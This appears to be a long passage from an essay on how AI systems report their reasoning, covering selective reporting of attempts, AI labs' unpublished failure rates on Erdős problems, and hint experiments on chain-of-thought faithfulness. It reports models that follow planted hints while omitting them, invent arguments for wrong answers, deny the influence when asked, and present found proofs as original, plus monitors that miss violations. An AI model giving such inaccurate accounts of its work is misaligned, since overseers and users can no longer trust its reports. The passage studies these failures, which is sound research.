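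*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish measurements of how useful their traces are for monitoring. It lists five conditions that monitoring requires, with an indicator for each. If several indicators show problems, monitoring first failed at the earliest unmet condition. Developers could add the two error rates for summaries to these measurements without releasing any private traces. Outsiders would have to trust the figures unless an independent auditor could check them. Even reliable averages wouldn't help the traveller find the sentence about single tickets in her own trace.

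Limiting access to researchers and customers also excludes some people who may have the most at stake. Someone denied a bank loan fits none of Chen and colleagues' tiers as a loan applicant. The bank is the customer, so it could buy access to a trace about her that she never sees.

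## When the way an answer was found is evidence about it

When a system could have reached its answer by luck, the reader needs to know how many attempts it made. That part of the process then belongs to the justification, even for a reader who has no interest in how the system works. The number of attempts doesn't matter for the factorization 8051 = 83 × 97, because anyone can check it by multiplying, but few answers are so easy to check.

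### One success out of twenty

Suppose a shop asks an AI system what sort of customer returns goods. The system tests 20 characteristics, such as age, postcode and length of surname, and in fact none of them matters. By the usual standard, a pattern is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, all 20 find nothing with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability that at least one finds a pattern that isn't there is

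1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Suppose the system reports only that customers with long surnames return more goods, and that chance would produce so strong a pattern 3% of the time. The manager can reproduce the 3% from the same records, but it is the right figure only for a test chosen in advance. If the system tried 20 useless characteristics and reported the best one, the probability of a result at least this strong is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. The manager therefore has very little reason to believe in the pattern, even though the report contains no false statement.

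The other 19 tests are therefore part of the justification. Once the manager knows about them, she can correct for them, for example by ignoring any result above 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%, which brings the probability of a false alarm back to just under 5%. She doesn't need to know why the system thought of surnames, or what it wrote while tidying the spreadsheet.

She also wouldn't need the list if she had better evidence. If the system settles on surnames and then tests them on next month's returns, that is one test chosen in advance, and the 19 earlier failures no longer matter. People who think a justification is enough can fairly cite this example, since the manager lacked evidence and the list is just one way to supply it. But new data is often expensive or doesn't exist, and then the list may be the best evidence she can get.

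### Why researchers leave analyses out

Scientists had this problem long before AI systems did. Even a single test involves many choices, such as which outliers to drop and which variables to include. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine researchers about their published studies and read their analysis scripts. One researcher's analysis of an experiment on how web design affects reading had nine decision points, which together allowed more than 5,000 ways of computing the final results. The median for the nine studies was 1,632, and the largest figure was over 25 million. These versions share most of their steps, so the formula for independent tests doesn't apply to them directly, but trying many of them can still produce a finding by chance.

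Liu and colleagues counted 52 cases in which a researcher had tried an analysis and then left it out of the paper. They sorted the reasons into four groups:

- In 15 cases the result was unwelcome, because it was not significant, was uninteresting or didn't fit the theory.
- In 5 cases it was much the same as the result in the paper.
- In 16 cases the researcher had decided that the method was incorrect.
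- In the other 16 the obstacle was social or a matter of presentation. One researcher was a second author, and said that many decisions about the manuscript went against his or her wishes.

Of the five researchers testing hypotheses fixed in advance, four left out results that weren't significant. One had run his analysis with and without age, with and without gender, and with both, and reported what he found interesting. The sample was small and mostly junior, and Liu and colleagues warn that it can't show how common these practices are.

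The less self-serving omissions can mislead too. Leaving out a similar result hides evidence that the conclusion holds up. A researcher may also more readily decide that a method is incorrect after seeing it give a disappointing answer. Someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell which of these happened.

An AI agent that analyses data faces the same choices, and it can run thousands of versions of an analysis in the time a person takes to run a few. If its developer rewards it for significant findings, it may well learn to report the best version and drop the rest. But the software that runs the agent can count every analysis automatically, so reporting an accurate count takes almost no effort. This is an advantage over the nine researchers, who were recalling their work afterwards and whose scripts didn't always keep the full history.

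### Attempts and imperfect checks

The number of attempts can matter even when someone checks the answer. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability p. A checker, which might be another AI model or a tired referee, passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

A checker with f = 2% would be quite good. If p = 20%, then out of 1,000 attempts 200 are right and 16 of the 800 wrong ones also pass, so about 93% of passing answers are right. If p = 1%, only 10 attempts are right and about 20 of the 990 wrong ones pass, so only about 34% of passing answers are right, although the checker hasn't changed and the solution may look just as good.

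The reader rarely knows p, but a run of failures is evidence about it. Suppose she starts by thinking p is equally likely to be 20% or 1%.

| The checker first passes | Probability that the answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt 1 | 85% |
| Attempt 11 | 61% |
| Attempt 40 | 34% |

By the fortieth attempt she can be almost certain that p is 1%. The failures matter only because they are evidence of this. If she already knew that p was 20%, she could attribute 39 failures to very bad luck, and the answer would still have a 93% probability of being right.

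With a perfect checker, f is 0 and the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, so the number of failures has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Improving an imperfect checker also makes the failures matter less. If a second checker also passed 2% of wrong answers, but made its mistakes independently of the first, an answer that passed both would have a 96% chance of being right even when p is 1%. A reader choosing between a list of failures and a second checker should usually choose the checker. But two language models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

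The calculation also assumes that each attempt starts fresh, but many systems revise an answer after each rejection. A revision may correct the mistake or replace it with one the checker doesn't detect. The count of attempts is the same either way, so the reader would need to see what changed between the last failed version and the one that passed.

### Proofs that a program has checked

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, comes close to f = 0. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. The checking program rejects a proof of a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, and a proof that assumes the result.

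GPT-6 Astra disproved one of these conjectures, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts. The two failures are no reason to doubt the disproof. A small doubt remains about whether the Lean version of the conjecture matches Erdős's own. Software wrote 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may exist. (Epoch AI is the research organisation that runs the test.)

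### Successes without the failures

A mathematician with a problem may want to know how likely a system is to solve it, and what that would cost. She can't tell from the system's published proofs, even if every one is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that without the failures nobody knows the success rate. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the well-known results as an existence proof that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but an existence proof doesn't establish how often it succeeds.

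In 2025, AI companies announced strong results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that the models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, like a group of students who work separately and hand in only the best script. If each student could solve a problem 30% of the time, a group of five would solve it 83% of the time, provided the group could always recognise a correct solution. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation couldn't validate how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

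In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes press interviews in which the mathematician Ursula Martin said that the company had put great resources into Erdős problems and got lucky with this one, and that nobody had heard about the failures. Rodrigo Ochigame complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. Neither said the disproof was wrong.

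OpenAI gave a price with its next batch of results, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presents "a selection of ten results". According to the passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, though it could also mean $2,000 for all ten. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent this much on without solving them.

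One remedy is to fix the list of problems beforehand and report on all of them. In February, outside mathematicians set the ten problems of the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers attempts at all ten. The Erdős test does the same and also fixes the budget. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

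Even with a fixed budget, the score depended on how the researchers counted spending. GPT-6 Astra had solved a third conjecture during this run. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the researchers had metered its spending at an older model's lower rates. At the real prices the solution had cost $405, so they took it off the score.

The researchers then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. Adding these in, the model solved five of the 68 at least once:

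| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On most of the other 63 conjectures it made between two and five attempts, 172 in all, and every one failed.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The run with the fixed budget solved two problems for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. A company that wanted to impress people could count only the cheapest success on each problem and truthfully announce five solutions for $1,586. The mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt needs the larger figures. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the five solutions shouldn't be read as a benchmark score, since the extra attempts followed no fixed rules.

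These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the conjectures, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI. It also links to full transcripts of some of Epoch AI's own successful attempts. Comparing the 17 with the earlier 2 doesn't measure progress, because the 17 include solutions by anyone, on any budget.

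### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. It disclosed more about its attempts than it had in August, saying that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

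This gives a rate of 372 out of 4,000 problems, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, which is about 6% of the problems posed. They compare the release with an earlier OpenAI announcement, which they say gave a success rate of 45%. The later problems may have been harder, but this is difficult to check because OpenAI hasn't published a list of the problems its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). A specialist in algebra also can't tell from a single overall rate whether the model is good at algebra.

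Like the $2,000 figure, the three-hour figure leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If it also spent three hours on each of those, it spent about 32 hours for each solved problem in the release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that a few results didn't come from the standard procedure. One of them is the most celebrated, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the proof took far more than three hours.

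The number of problems posed also affects how likely some of the proofs are to be right. Hindustan Times counted 127 problems, about a third, whose solutions came with code for a proof checker. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%. Most of the results therefore depended on less reliable checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote a proof for all 4,000 problems and a checker passed 372 of them, including 2% of all the wrong proofs. About 74 of the 372 would then be wrong. If the same checker had passed 372 proofs from only 600 problems, about 5 would be wrong.

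The real risk is probably lower than the first of these figures, because the Lean proofs are much safer and the model may have reported that it couldn't solve many of the problems. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had found 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research mathematics. They also say nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

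OpenAI had outside advice on what to disclose from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which nine mathematicians had formed after an earlier dispute. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, quotes the group's view that companies would ideally not test advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. As long as they do, the group wants details of how they got their results. These include the model's name, the prompts and the cost of the computing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

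OpenAI followed some of this advice. It withheld the model's name and the computing figures for individual problems. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI is wrong to call these summaries reasoning traces. Engadget and International Business Times reported that OpenAI released no prompts, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten problems, so OpenAI may have added them later.

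Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's description of the procedure. The company said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. He was talking about how the model found the proofs, not whether they are correct.

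### Where a proof came from

A proof can be correct without being new. If a system copied it from an old journal, Lean would still accept it, and a reader might trust it more because a referee had already read it. But the original author should get the credit. The copied proof is also weaker evidence that the system can invent arguments, because finding a paper is a different skill.

With Erdős's problems, it is easy to confuse finding an existing proof with discovering a new one. Quanta Magazine reports that the status of 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier. A system can therefore "solve" an open problem by finding a forgotten paper, which is useful if the system explains that it did so. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to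 AI*, language models tend to present such proofs as original. The article's example is a proof from the company Axiom Math that turned out to be a misrepresented result of a literature search.

Many cases are less clear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as real research, and say it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved had been obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known methods. Bloom doesn't think this is true of the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers.

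A process report can partly show where an answer came from. If the system searched for papers, its log can list the ones it opened. But a model can also draw on text from its training without looking anything up, and then the log won't record the source. Asking the model may not help either, since it may be unable to identify the source.

What the model could have had access to is often better evidence. In the Erdős test, the models had no internet connection, only a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so the model can't have copied a known one. It could conceivably have found a forgotten one, but this is less likely because mathematicians had closely studied most of the problems Bloom chose in recent decades.

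This kind of evidence is harder to get when the earlier work is unpublished. After OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Checking the Lean code wouldn't resolve the dispute. An investigator would need records of the model's training data, prompts and anything it looked up, and OpenAI would hold those records.

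### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks for more about origin than about failures. It calls on mathematicians to:

- include a section in their papers that discloses the tools and computing resources they used;
- give precise and complete references, with formal proofs where these are feasible and appropriate;
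- make an active effort to find and credit the sources behind a result, and state explicitly where they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

The last request suits language models well, because an author who can't find out where a model got an idea can at least tell readers so, instead of letting them assume the idea is new.

The declaration also criticises companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts without the information scientists need to evaluate them. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the same standards as everyone else. But it doesn't ask anyone to disclose prompts, the number of attempts, the problems a system failed to solve or its success rate. Some of these disclosures arguably fall under the open science principles that the declaration endorses in general terms.

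The omission makes sense for an ordinary paper, since mathematicians have never had to list their failures and a correct proof doesn't depend on them. It matters more when a company uses the paper to advertise a model. The company could name the model, state how much computing one successful proof took and credit every source, and readers would still not know that the same model had failed on 300 similar problems.

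## Whether the reported process must be the real one

A system that reports three attempts at a proof when it made forty leaves the reader worse off than if it had reported nothing. Software can count the attempts, but to learn the model's reasons, readers mostly depend on what it writes about itself. Researchers have tried to measure how often those accounts match the model's actual reasoning, and they disagree about what the results show.

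### Planting a hint

For most answers, nobody knows what really led the model to them, so there is nothing to compare the trace with. The hint test gets round this by adding one influence that the researchers know about. Anthropic ran it in April 2025 on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers A.
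2. Ask the same question with a hint that the answer is C. This might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours C, or fake metadata that gives C as the answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model now answers C.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so a few of these changes may have nothing to do with the hint. But if C becomes much more common when the hint points to it, the hint is the obvious explanation. A trace that argues for C without mentioning the hint has then left out something that affected the answer.

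Averaged over all kinds of hint, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the hints being used. Many traces contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the trace contains a long argument for fish.

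A trace that doesn't mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose a stray remark in the question determines 10% of answers, and the trace mentions the remark in 25% of those cases and never in the others. Out of 1,000 answers, the remark determines 100, and 75 of their traces omit it, as do the traces of the other 900. Finding no mention of the remark therefore lowers the chance that it determined the answer only from 10% to about 8% (75 in 975).

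The percentages depend a good deal on how researchers run the test. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's training in reasoning. Anthropic notes that its questions may have been too easy to require a trace, and that ordinary questions don't come with hints.

But ordinary questions do contain other things that could sway a model. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example multiple-choice questions with the options rearranged so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions where it was wrong. Their explanations defended the choice and never mentioned the pattern.

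### Telling models to mention hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 newer models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 9,154 trials where every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When Mehta only told the models to think step by step, 20.7% of the responses mentioned the hint. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average was 21.8% when Mehta told the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning, and the increase could easily be chance.

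These figures look like Anthropic's, but Mehta counted every question that contained a hint, including those where the model ignored it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model chose Gross Domestic Product and didn't mention the tag in its explanation. Nothing is wrong with that explanation, because the tag had no effect on the answer.

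Mehta's tally of outcomes is a better measure of the problem. In 382 (10%) of the 3,819 main trials without an instruction to report hints, models chose the hinted wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. Even that figure may be slightly too high, since they would have got some of those questions wrong without the hint.

Telling the model to look for hints and report them makes it disclose real hints, but it also produces many false reports. When Mehta gave this instruction, every response in the main experiment mentioned the hint. But in 220 further trials with the same instruction and no hint, 68.2% of responses still reported one. At these rates, if one question in ten contained a hint, 1,000 questions would produce 100 true reports and about 614 false ones, so only 14% of reports would be correct.

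In a separate comparison, the instruction was also associated with worse answers. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta didn't match the questions across the two conditions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the change.

The false reports may be less common than they look. Mehta's software detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", and nobody checked its results by hand. If it searched the responses to questions without hints in the same way, it would have counted "I notice no hints here" as a false report. The same weakness affects the perfect score in the main experiment. The study still gives good reason to doubt that an instruction can fix the problem, but human readers need to check the 68.2% figure.

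Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of the trials with ordinary instructions, the model said it had noticed one. Mehta concludes that models omit hints deliberately, but answers to a leading question are weak evidence for that. Mehta also counted 317 trials in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied it when asked. This is consistent with the 99.4% figure only if most of those models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. In that case, models' later accounts would be least reliable when they had followed a hint without mentioning it, which is when readers most need those accounts.

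### Leaving something out and making something up

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like Anthropic's that a trace alone isn't an adequate explanation of a model's answer. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces and found that 217 relied on the trace as an account of the model's actual computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the total at 244, so the count depends somewhat on how the papers are sorted. They think people can keep using traces, but that anyone who presents one as an explanation should test it first and publish the result.

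They also suggest that traces differ from the computation because a model does many things at once, while a text has to describe them one after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 might at the same time recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a calculation and recognise a familiar type of question. The trace will probably include only one of these.

Some tests of faithfulness are hard to interpret because a model may have more than one way to reach its answer. In one common test, researchers delete a step such as "144 = 12 × 12" and see whether the answer changes. If the model still answers 12, they conclude that the step had little effect. But the model may have relied on that step originally and used another method only after it was deleted.

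Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts a trace as unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention the hint. A short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, so a trace can be incomplete without being false. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the relevant traces failed it. They then looked for signs that the failed traces had played a real part in the answer.

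Their most informative experiment separates two ways in which a hint can work. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the written steps, which then change the answer. To tell these apart, the researchers mixed questions and traces, and measured the probability that the model gave to the hinted answer. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Question | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
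| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is the second probability minus the first, or 20 percentage points. The indirect effect is the third minus the first, or 35 points. The model in the third row is not given the hint, so the hint must have affected the answer through the trace, even if the trace doesn't mention it. For hints that cited a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models, on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect.

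The written steps therefore had some effect on the answer. However, the researchers selected the traces using an AI judge that was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of all the traces that did. But when the researchers repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, the results held up.

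Another of their arguments is less convincing. They generated many traces for each question and asked how often at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that single traces omit the hint for lack of space. But if each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be

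1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%.

The figure rises because there are more chances to mention the hint, whatever the reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure hardly rose for other kinds of hint, which they think random variation wouldn't produce. Random variation could produce this if the traces rarely mentioned those hints. At a rate of 0.2% per trace, the figure would reach only about 3% with 16 traces. In any case, a user normally sees at most one trace.

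The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Suppose a hint points to the answer "fish", and the model's trace then contains an argument for fish but doesn't mention the hint. If the argument moved the model towards fish, the trace shows part of what led to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava would say. It also omits the hint that prompted the argument, which Barez and colleagues would call a failure of completeness. Someone judging the argument on its merits may not need to know about the hint, but someone asking why the model changed its answer does, because the hint is the main reason.

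### When the model can't do without its trace

Models seem to omit hints from their traces less often when they have to write something down to use them. A model can use a note that the answer is C without any working, but if the note gives the answer in a complicated code, the decoding will probably appear in the trace. The *June August 2025 progress report* from METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a test that gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its trace to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

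Some of the tests in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts listed the solutions, and a monitor had to work out from the trace which steps the model had taken. Across all its tests, OpenAI found that traces from most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly informative, and that longer traces tended to be more informative.

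METR's finding is encouraging for hard problems, but which problems are hard for a model keeps changing. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and reported in November 2026 that the newer ones can increasingly solve difficult problems without writing detailed intermediate steps. The researchers attribute this to the models' design, training and greater ability, and to efforts to save computing. They add that it doesn't prove any intention to deceive. If a model no longer has to write out a solution, though, METR's finding offers less assurance about what the model does write.

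Claude 3.5 Haiku needed no written steps to add 36 and 59, and its later explanation that it carried the 1 was false. A larger model may likewise solve a page of algebra without written steps and then give a false explanation of how it did so.

Even a trace that the model needs may not mean what it appears to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models that could write a row of dots before answering solved problems they had previously failed. The dots contain no reasoning, but producing them gives the model more computation. Other researchers found that models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

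Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this more carefully. They used fixed rules to split each question into steps, so they could check every step in a trace. They then trained models on examples with correct answers but either correct or incorrect traces. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily make the answers worse.

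These results show that a right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are right, or that the model used them as a person would. They don't show that the traces of commercial models are meaningless, because researchers had trained the models in these studies on purpose-built examples.

The same study found that training on R1's long traces produced the most accurate models, but 100 participants rated those traces the hardest to interpret. Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the text used to train a model from the text shown to users. That seems sensible, but someone would then have to check whether the text shown to users is faithful to the training text, and whether the training text is faithful to the model.

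### Asking the model afterwards

If a trace leaves something out, the reader may be able to ask the model about it. OpenAI tried this with four of its reasoning models, asking, for example, whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its original trace. A monitor that read both the reply and the new trace behind it detected more than it had before the follow-up question. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI's explanation is that "models are not forthcoming in their answers to the user", although their traces reveal more.

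OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. If they hold up, they are bad news for ordinary users, who see the reply and at best a summary of the new trace. OpenAI also likens the method to "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, and was still comparing the two approaches in December 2025. Confessions raise the same difficulty as Mehta's instruction to report hints. They are useful only if the model confesses when it has done something wrong and doesn't when it hasn't, so a test has to count both missed and false confessions.

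Anthropic and OpenAI don't promise users that a trace is a true account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic describes an ideal in which everything in the trace is understandable and faithful, but says that actual traces don't meet it. OpenAI's standard is not to penalise, during training, what a model writes in its trace.

Removing the penalty takes away a reason to conceal an influence, but it doesn't give the model a reason to mention one. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that statements appear in a trace because they help the model solve the problem. Mentioning a hint may not help, since the model can use the hint without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that training judges a trace by the answer it leads to. A trace can therefore do well in training without describing how the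 model reached the answer.

### Which purposes need a faithful account

A reader checking a proof doesn't need to know how the model actually found it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. A model asked for the perimeter may write that the longest side is 16, then use 13 in the next line and get the correct total of 30. A report that gives 13 throughout justifies the answer better than the model's original reasoning, because 5² + 12² = 13², but it leaves out a mistake the model really made.

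Teaching doesn't require the reported process to be the real one. A child who wants to add 36 and 59 should learn to carry the 1, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku added them differently. The model's explanation was useful for teaching, but it was false as an account of what the model had done. The model could have avoided the falsehood by describing the method only as a way to add the numbers. The learner would lose nothing, and developers could reasonably expect this of any after-the-fact explanation.

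Advice from an expert system is less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. That explanation can be enough for treating one patient, because the doctor can check it against her results. But a hospital deciding whether to keep using the model for thousands of patients also needs to know about the matching, since the model will probably fail on patients who look like earlier cases but have something else.

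Whether a report of abandoned paths must describe what the system really did depends on what the report contains. "This method fails when n = 7" is useful even if the system never tried the method, because a researcher can test n = 7 herself. But "Forty attempts at this method got nowhere" is useful only if the attempts took place. Likewise, the number of tests reported for a statistical result is useful only if the system ran that many.

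Finding the cause of an error requires knowing the real process. Suppose a model that adds the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did answers 85 to 36 + 59 and explains that it used the school method. An engineer who believes this will conclude that it failed to carry the 1. She will test other sums that involve carrying and expect answers that are ten too low. If the real cause was a poor estimate of the rough size, the model could also give answers that are ten too high, or get 42 + 37 wrong, which involves no carrying. Her tests would miss those errors, and training the model to carry wouldn't fix any of them.

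Detecting a hidden influence requires the real process too, but the hint tests show that a trace is a poor way to rule one out. A trace works better as a source of leads, such as a mention of the applicant's postcode that the bank using the model can investigate. Even without such a mention, the bank can change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes. This test doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

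Such a test can miss an influence when a second reason would lead to the same decision. If the system would refuse an applicant for either her postcode or her low income, changing the postcode alone makes no difference. To find that the postcode matters, the bank has to raise the income first and then change the postcode. It also has to think of testing the postcode.

A convincing trace can even make a checker miss more violations. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or published the number of records, and in other tests reading the trace helped. An auditor would still benefit from examining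 the actions before reading the trace.

The real reasons matter most when holding someone to account, because the decision-maker has to answer for them. Say a bank refuses a loan and blames the applicant's credit card balance. She pays it off and applies again, but the bank refuses again because its AI system was relying on her postcode both times. She has lost time and money. Even if her balance would have justified the first refusal, the bank may have treated her unfairly by using her postcode, and a good justification would hide that. Some laws require decision-makers to give the actual reasons for a decision, partly to prevent this.

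One objection is that people can't meet this standard either. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her decision. Barez and colleagues give three replies. First, institutions in critical fields can check what people say against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's trace unchecked. Second, training can separate a model's stated reasoning from its actual reasoning, even by accident, and people don't normally go through training like that. Third, researchers can inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

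The first two replies are reasons for caution about traces. The third is the best argument for holding AI systems to a higher standard than people, though the tools for looking inside large models are still limited. It is much easier to repeat a decision with one detail changed. A bank can do this with a model as often as it likes, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application. The applicant usually can't do it herself, so if the bank gives her a reason, the bank should test it this way.

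## What reading the process does for people

Even a faithful account of how a system reached its answer is useful only if people read it and are better off afterwards. "Better off" can mean at least four things:

- Trust: the reader is more willing to rely on the system.
- Accuracy: she gets more answers right with the system's help.
- Error detection: she notices when an answer or its working is wrong.
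- Learning: she does better on later problems by herself.

More trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. A student who reads how a system factored 8051 might trust the system more without getting any better at noticing wrong factors, or at factoring 8057 on their own. So a gain in one of the four is weak evidence of a gain in another.

### Answers, summaries and full traces

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logic questions like those on the LSAT, a law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI assistant at least once per question. One group saw only the assistant's answers, and another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the assistant was right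 half the time, so anyone who copied it would score about 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
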